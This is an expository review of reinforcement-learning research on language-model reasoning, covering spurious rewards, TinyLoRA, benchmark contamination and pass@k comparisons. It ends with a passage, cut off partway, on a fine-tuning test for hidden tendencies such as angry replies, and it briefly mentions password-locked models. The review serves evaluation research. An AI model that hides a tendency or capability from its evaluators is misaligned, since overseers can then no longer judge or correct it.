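| Intervention on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Solved sail problem in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training for more varied output, no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
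| Reward for the right answer to the sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The third row comes from training on an entropy term alone, which encourages the model to spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens. Twenty steps raised the score by 27.4 points, although nothing in the training depended on whether an answer was right. With more steps, the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the gain came from fixing the format. More varied output would also make a model less likely to get stuck in a loop.

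A format reward, given for any readable answer, produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and 67% of the average gain. The remaining 7.4 points on MATH-500, about 37 problems, may reflect better reasoning. Training on only the last step of the sail problem, the cube root, did no better on MATH-500 than the format reward, which suggests that practising a solution with several steps contributed something. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many saved models by their results on the test benchmarks.

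For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompting worked nearly as well as training. Adding the sail problem and a solution the model had written to the prompt raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RLVR, so prompting alone achieved 87% of the gain. The four solved examples that Qwen's developers use for this test raised the score only to 59.2%. Using that score as the baseline would make RLVR's contribution look much larger than it was.

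Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below those from the models' developers or from standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

### TinyLoRA

Ordinary LoRA trains about three million parameters on Llama 3 8B, even with rank-one additions. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one parameter.

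TinyLoRA starts from a singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix W into simple components ordered by strength. It keeps only the strongest few (two in the main experiments) and stores them in three frozen matrices, U, Σ and V. The adapted weights are

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices that also stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how strongly each random recombination of the components counts. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers, which reduces the total further.

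Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, or 196 in all. The 13-parameter version appears to use one number for each group of up to 16 matrices, with that number scaling a fixed random change in every matrix of the group.

Morris and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
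|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had one. The model was also instruction-tuned, not a base model.

But another table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a score that Morris and colleagues took from another team's evaluation. In that table the model reaches 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, so the gain is 3.6 points rather than 15. Since the untrained model scored 76% in one evaluation and 88.2% in the other, about 12 of the 15 points were available without any training. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely causes are the prompt and the way the test extracts answers. If so, the 83% reached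 with SFT is lower than what the untrained model could score under a better evaluation.

The results on harder problems are more impressive. After training on 8,523 difficult competition problems, the model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the two smaller runs achieved 66% and 87% of the full gain. The starting scores again came from the other team, so some doubt remains here too about how much of the gain comes from format.

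Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the result of full training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and training only has to change the style, for instance by making answers longer.

### Few bits and little noise

Morris and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage over SFT to how much information the adapter must absorb under each method. A written solution contains many tokens, and SFT trains the model to make all of them more likely, without distinguishing those that matter from wording that doesn't affect the answer. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so k attempts at a problem provide at most k bits. Attempts also differ in ways unrelated to the reward, but the effects of these differences tend to cancel out over many attempts, while the signal from features associated with success adds up.

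Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each make 90,000 attempts, which could provide up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what 13 parameters can hold. The argument is therefore about how a tiny adapter uses its capacity. An adapter can lower its SFT loss by imitating the wording of its training examples, but GRPO doesn't reward this. Tan and colleagues' experiment on addition supports the argument, since their SFT adapter stored more about its particular training examples than their GRPO adapter did.

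The gap may also exist because SFT used solutions that someone else had written, while GRPO used the model's own. When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked a password-locked model's ability to criticize code, demonstrations written by the strong model worked better than reference ones. Running SFT on Qwen's own correct solutions would show whether the number of bits or the source of the text matters more. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own outputs may work differently.

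SFT with 13 parameters still gained 7 of about 19 possible points, which is compatible with the earlier results for randomly chosen parameters.

### Rewards from a coin flip

If rewards work because they carry a little clean information, a reward with no information should do nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training:

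| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer the untrained model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Wrong answers can still provide some guidance, because many are close to the right ones and the model has to finish its solution to give any answer. It is harder to see how rewarding attempts by coin flip could help. If most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are too, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so their effects should cancel.

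Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update moves the model. For each token, GRPO divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the attempt. Once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocks updates that would move it further out but allows those that would bring it back. A token that started at a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, so the corrections roughly balance. A token that started at 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08, so it is only ever corrected upward. Tokens the model already strongly favours therefore tend to become more likely still. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though individual runs sometimes improved or worsened a lot by chance.

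Training with coin-flip rewards helps only if the model's most common behaviour is a good one. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it used code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with the random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

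The problems it solves with code might simply be easier, so the researchers also forced every solution to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." No training was involved:

| Model | Usual start | Forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

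Adding a single sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards. This is good evidence that the random rewards mostly brought out an existing strategy of using code. It also helps explain why random and other uninformative rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models, which did not benefit from using code.

The use of code cannot fully explain the gains, because almost any disturbance seems to help this model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. When the researchers rewarded only solutions without Python, the wrong-answer reward also kept its full gain on MATH-500, but the reward for boxed answers no longer improved the score.

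When right answers were rewarded, the model's use of code first rose, then fell as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' pretraining, right-answer rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control. On MATH-500, subtracting the gain from random rewards would leave 7.7 points from the information in the right answers, close to the 7.4-point gap between right-answer and format rewards in the one-problem experiment.

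### Memorized test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it completed no problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data.

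That alone doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. The model improved steadily when the reward depended on how close its answer was to the right one. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding errors made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

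The experiment changed more than contamination, though. The new problems are pure calculation, and writing code that the model cannot run may help less with those than with choosing a method for a competition problem. The training problems changed too, and the reward for right answers gave partial credit, which the random reward could not match. The results show that random rewards do not help with everything, but they don't establish that random rewards helped on MATH-500 because of memory.

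A model may also combine memory and skill. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, where a memorized answer would not help. But it stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story. The model may have memorized types of problem along with a method for each.

Prompt format affects these results too. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when prompted in Qwen's chat layout, which they had not seen in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it had without that layout.

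Two later papers disagree about the role of memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and wrong rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but that doesn't show whether the model had seen the test problems, which is what matters here. Its stronger argument is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it produces few wrong attempts for a coin flip to reward by mistake.

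### Random rewards as a test of what a model can reach

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, turned the puzzle into a measuring tool. A fine-tuned model's success is ambiguous because the training may have taught it the task. Coin flips cannot tell a model which answers are right, so an improvement must come from what the model already had together with what the training questions contain. Formally,

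I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where R is the reward, C is whether the response is correct, H is the training so far, X is the question and I is mutual information. If someone replaced the answer key with a wrong one, the training would go exactly as before.

Reachability here means the best average performance that a model can get to with a given kind and amount of training. The average gain from coin-flip training is a lower bound on how much a model can improve without feedback about correctness.

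Mao and colleagues applied the test to saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining and midtraining. They used newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. After 34 billion tokens, neither right-answer rewards nor coin-flip rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved only 2.5% of problems, but right-answer rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points and coin-flip rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, it solved 13.5%, and coin-flip rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

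The middle result shows that random rewards can fail to reveal an ability the model already has. Five hundred steps of right-or-wrong feedback seem unlikely to have taught the model most of arithmetic from nothing, so it probably had much of the ability already, yet random rewards brought out little of it. A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that an ability was already present, but a small gain is little evidence either way.

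The gains also varied a lot between runs. In the midtraining version, four of eight runs reached 59.0–77.5% and produced nearly all of the average gain. Across twelve versions from midtraining, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Picking the best run also reintroduces the answer key, because the runs must be scored to find the best one. The averages are therefore safer to rely on than the best scores.

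One experiment bears directly on the argument from accuracy in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Mao and colleagues trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early midtraining on exactly the same responses with the same coin flips. The average gains over 16 runs were:

| Source of the responses | Gain, end of pretraining | Gain, early midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Version from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
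| Version from early midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Better responses helped both versions, but the later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of responses, so response quality cannot be the only factor.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23%. The model cannot learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so the improvement was elicitation. But the instruction could easily have brought out better formatting, and they accept that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably. The experiment rules out memorized answers and teaching by the reward, but it cannot distinguish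 better mathematical skill from better formatting.

### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

Qwen models also responded more to TinyLoRA than Llama models did. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five.

Part of the difference is that Qwen had more room to improve. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended about 20% of its responses in repetition and Llama-3.2-3B about 2%, so learning to finish an answer helped Qwen far more. Qwen's training data also included many of the test problems, and it solved them well when it used code, but it did so only some of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, still calls the explanation open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

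Llama also seems to respond to random rewards. Mao and colleagues report that in their random-token experiment, Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as OLMo and Qwen. The OLMo results suggest that such differences between models may come from midtraining data. The OLMo versions from the end of pretraining and early midtraining have the same design and size, and the later version was trained on only about 0.1% more text, but that text was curated and included task-specific material. If Qwen's developers used a lot of similar data, its models would already have been ready to improve from training on one problem, training 13 parameters or receiving random rewards.

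## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

A rise in first-attempt accuracy may only mean that a model solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers compare pass@k at large k before and after training to see whether reinforcement learning also lets the model solve new problems.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The best-known comparison is by Yue and colleagues, who tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts.

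They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a training run on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve, because it can raise the success rate on some problems and lower it to zero on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

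The trained models solved almost no problems that the models they started from had not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which was new.

This is good evidence that RLVR mainly made these models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, as one would expect if training on one problem, or training only 13 parameters, can produce most of the gain. It also fell well short of making them reliable on all such problems. After 450 steps, the model solved 28.3% of new problems on the first attempt, while the untrained model could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts.

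The method can detect when training enables a model to solve new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still clearly outperformed its base model when both had many attempts at each problem. Those solutions could teach it methods that the base model lacked.

It is less certain that RLVR makes models unable to solve problems they could solve before. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, and at the first comparison all six versions solved slightly more of MATH-500 within 256 attempts (96.4–97.4%) than the base model did (96.2%). In the run above, the clearest losses came later in training. Less varied output does not fully explain these losses, because making a trained model's output as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap.

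### Lucky guesses and rare successes

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model narrows an answer to 100 equally plausible numbers and guesses among them, it has a 92% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. This could favour base models, whose answers vary more than those of a trained model that keeps repeating the same mistake.

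Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading the models' work on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In grade-school maths, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable because the model occasionally got them right without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a valid solution to five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model to four of six.

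These numbers are small, but guessing seems to help both models about equally. The base models also caught up in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

The other objection is that no finite number of failures shows that a model can't solve a problem. If it fails k independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as

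1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a model fails all of its independent attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate per attempt is 4.6% for 64 attempts, 1.2% for 256 and 0.3% for 1,024. The base model may therefore be able to solve a problem that only the trained model solved in testing, and the trained model may still be able to solve one that it appears to have stopped solving.

Yue and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by measuring how well the base model could predict the trained model's solutions. They found these solutions about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. But they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. The measure also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it could hide a few unlikely tokens that determined the result.

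### Problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They found 29 such grade-school problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

The criterion for choosing problems made this result very likely. A problem counted as unsolved if the untrained model got it wrong in a single attempt, always taking the most probable next token. But it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average when it sampled at random. The experiment shows that one wrong answer is poor evidence of inability, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning can solve problems that the model almost never solves.

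Du and colleagues also examined a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training substantially changed only about ten features. Those it strengthened mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, formatting and the start of new steps, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

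Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model had a similar effect to training. The share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after training. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly, so the first stage of training mainly improved how the model presented answers it could already work out.

After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. Du and colleagues describe it as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. But the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, since they measured accuracy rather than which problems it could ever solve.

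### Replacing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to give a base model the benefits of reinforcement learning without training it. They used 120 AIME problems to test Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy of it trained with GRPO.

In their main experiment, both models read the solution so far at every step. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the program inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table compares it with smaller changes:

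| What wrote the solution | Accuracy | Share of the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". This common word contains no mathematics, so any improvement it produces is clearly elicitation. But the 35% figure is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

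Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning simply sharpens the base model, making its probable responses more probable still. They used power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses y with probabilities proportional to

p(y)^α

where p is the base model's probability and α was 4. If one response starts out twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as probable. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% of the gain from training. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones, while always choosing the most probable next token scored 16.7% and 13.3%.

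This is evidence against simple sharpening, but not against elicitation. RLVR favours correct responses, which need not be the most probable under the base model, and power sampling does not take correctness into account. The sampler also performed poorly on long solutions, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A better sampler or a higher length limit might improve the results.

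The trained model may have learned a lot even though it supplied only 4% of the tokens, because each borrowed token affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, while the base model's own solutions averaged only 3,248.

The choice of tokens was also hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful solutions they examined, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model had apparently learned which token helped at which point, which depends on the whole solution so far. However, the base model wrote the remaining 96% of the tokens, so it could already do most of the work once steered in the right direction.

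Within 256 attempts, the combination also solved more problems (67.5%) than the base model (61.6%) or the trained model (61.4%) alone. The lead over the trained model is probably real (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points), but the lead over the base model could be noise. A trained model's score over many attempts can therefore understate the value of what it learned. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the base model could never have found the combination's solutions by itself.

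### Combining skills

A model may have every skill a problem requires and still fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used functions that change a string of characters. For example, if f reverses a word and g puts it in capitals, then g(f("cat")) is "TAC".

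The models first learned what each function did. Reinforcement learning on chains of at most two functions then enabled them to work out combinations they had not seen, including longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model had learned that task's basic skills. Because the researchers made up the functions and controlled what the models learned about them, the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

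Later experiments suggest that this works only if the model can already combine skills at least occasionally. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning led to large gains on chains of three to five parts if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but to no improvement if it had included only single problems, even though the model had all the separate skills.

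*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first fine-tuned on combined examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half as much training as the run that failed. With a simpler set of functions, the figures were 48% and 61%. Reinforcement learning alone probably failed because successes were too rare to reinforce.

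*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The two would be compatible if Yuan and colleagues' models sometimes solved two-function problems before reinforcement learning. Training would then have made an existing ability to combine skills reliable and extended it to longer chains.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a small artificial language, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This doesn't show that the pretrained model could not solve them, but it is better evidence than a comparison on ordinary maths benchmarks, where nobody outside the developer knows what the base model has seen.

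Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often scoring above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, it could combine features it had learned separately, which it could hardly do before, but it still failed on new kinds of motion. The paper's explanation is that joining two pieces of code is easier than inventing a new step in an argument.

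Park, Kaur and Arora note in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills in new ways with learning to solve longer versions of the same problem.

### Five uncertain steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how a model could become able to solve long problems without practising them. If a problem has M steps and the model gets each one right independently, its chance of solving the whole problem is

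P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

With five steps and a 30% chance of getting each right, P is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, P becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Each step is a little over twice as likely to succeed, but the whole solution is 69 times as likely. The table shows the chance of at least one success:

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 16.8% |
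| 8 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented systems of calculation. In one, each element is three letters that stand for numbers (A = 0, B = 1 and so on), and the model adds two elements position by position. The alphabet starts again after Z, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

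One study focused on test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and they solved those problems in 60% of attempts on average. Lucky guesses can't explain success rates that high. The models' accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of their accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

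This shows that reinforcement learning can turn problems a model almost never solves into ones it solves regularly. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define a model as lacking a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But in their example, the untrained model would succeed about once in 400 attempts. It would probably fail all of 128 attempts, yet have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME, so the same capability could count as new in one study and already present in the other.

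The change is also small when measured in bits, as earlier. Raising the probability of a response to a prompt from 0.24% to 16.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.8 bits on that prompt.

The formula assumes that the model can choose the right steps and only has trouble carrying them out. That is reasonable for a chain of additions written out in the question, but less so for a proof, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the steps. This may be why training on separate skills helped so little in *OMEGA*. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

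Training on single operations had a cost as well. The Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

### Hints from a stronger model

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, someone else can show it a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method around this idea. Each round has three stages:

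1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, to find those it solves rarely or never.
2. The researchers fine-tune it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems.
3. They train it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

They ran three rounds on each of five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before. The training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

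The teacher's solutions were for other problems, so they could not have revealed the test answers. But the model may have learned useful methods from them, so the result isn't evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with ordinary RLVR and with no training, but not with training on the teacher's solutions only, which would have shown how much reinforcement learning added.

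The starting scores are another reason for caution. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If the models often failed because their answers were badly formatted or too long, training on a few dozen short, well-formatted solutions could have fixed that without making the models better at mathematics.

The paper counts 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed at first, but the model's reported scores imply 53. Without this model, the total is 173 newly solved problems out of 452, or 38%, which is still a large share.

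### Searching for information

Zhai and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR on questions that required searching documents. They measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can have up to T rounds of searching. The number of rounds matters for questions such as what nationality a film's director is. A model that doesn't know the director has to find the name before it can search for the nationality, so making many attempts with only one search each may not help.

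They allowed 64 attempts with up to five rounds each and tested 100 questions of each type:

| Type of question | Solved only after reinforcement learning | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do on the last type. The evidence for this is weak, since the model gained five and lost one. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

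The mathematics results give an idea of the noise. The training included no mathematics, yet six problems switched between solved and unsolved. Random sampling easily explains this, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time. Even if training left that 1% unchanged, there would be about a 50% chance that only one of the two versions solved the problem.

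The two types of search question together give ten gains and two losses, a split that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the model could answer more search questions after training. But the counts for the two types are identical, so they provide no evidence for Zhai and colleagues' claim that the effect was specific to questions where one search depends on another.

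The comparison with SFT is firmer. On questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved only one that the other didn't. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But part of the difference comes from questions that the model could solve before SFT but not after.

The effect of more attempts was also the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. With one attempt, the untrained model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% compared with 33.5%, but the trained model took the lead at about four attempts. One likely reason is that the trained model's searches were slightly more varied, with an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 before training and 14.7 after SFT.

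Neither version gained much from more than two rounds, so reinforcement learning had not taught the model to search for longer. Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that it made the model more likely to use the base model's strategies that more often led to a right answer.

### What counts as new

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a "new" solution. No solution is new if the base model must have had zero chance of producing it, because every text has some positive probability. But reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model fails to find within a stated number of attempts. Wang and colleagues showed this for 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 and found that it rarely happened in ordinary training on mathematics and programming.

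"New" could also mean that the model gains a fact or basic skill it had no trace of before. None of these experiments shows that rewarding right answers can do this by itself, and neither side claims that it can. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may not add new knowledge. Yue and colleagues describe RLVR as making some of the base model's existing behaviour more likely, as do Zhai and colleagues. The two sides still disagree about whether a reliable solution made of previously unreliable steps should be called a new capability.

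How far repeated training can go is also a factual question that a better definition won't settle. In Wang and colleagues' example, each step initially succeeds 30% of the time, so the success rate on a ten-step problem is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. Once each step succeeds 70% of the time, the rate is 2.8%, which is high enough for RLVR to train on the ten-step problem directly. That could then raise the success rate on still longer problems enough to train on them too. Each stage would only reinforce something the model already did sometimes, but the final model could regularly write solutions that the base model would essentially never have produced.

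Cai et al. and Du et al. both cite work in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. In Yue et al.'s longest run, however, the number of solvable problems fell.

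## Tendencies a model has but rarely shows

Any large language model can write dialogue for a villain or a liar, because its pretraining text contains plenty of both. It is unclear how readily the model behaves that way when nobody asks it to. Ordinary tests can miss a tendency that appears only in unusual situations.

Suppose one assistant replies angrily to users in one in a thousand conversations and another in one in a million. A test of 50 conversations will probably find no angry replies from either. But if someone trains both on examples of angry replies, the first should begin replying angrily after less training, because its starting probability is higher.

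### Training a random share of the parameters

Kane and colleagues turned this idea into a test called limited-parameter fine-tuning:

1. Collect 200 to 500 examples of an assistant blatantly showing the suspected behaviour.
2. Pick a random fraction of the trainable parameters and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every few steps, have the model answer new prompts, and have another language model score how strongly the answers show the behaviour.
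4. Repeat with other fractions, up to all the parameters.
5. Do the same with controls, which are either similar models thought to lack the behaviour or other behaviours that nobody suspects in this model.

A model that learns the suspected behaviour faster than the controls do, or from fewer parameters, probably had the tendency already.

The fraction matters because training can be too weak or too strong to reveal a difference. As a simplified example, suppose that training multiplies the odds of an angry reply by the same factor in both assistants:

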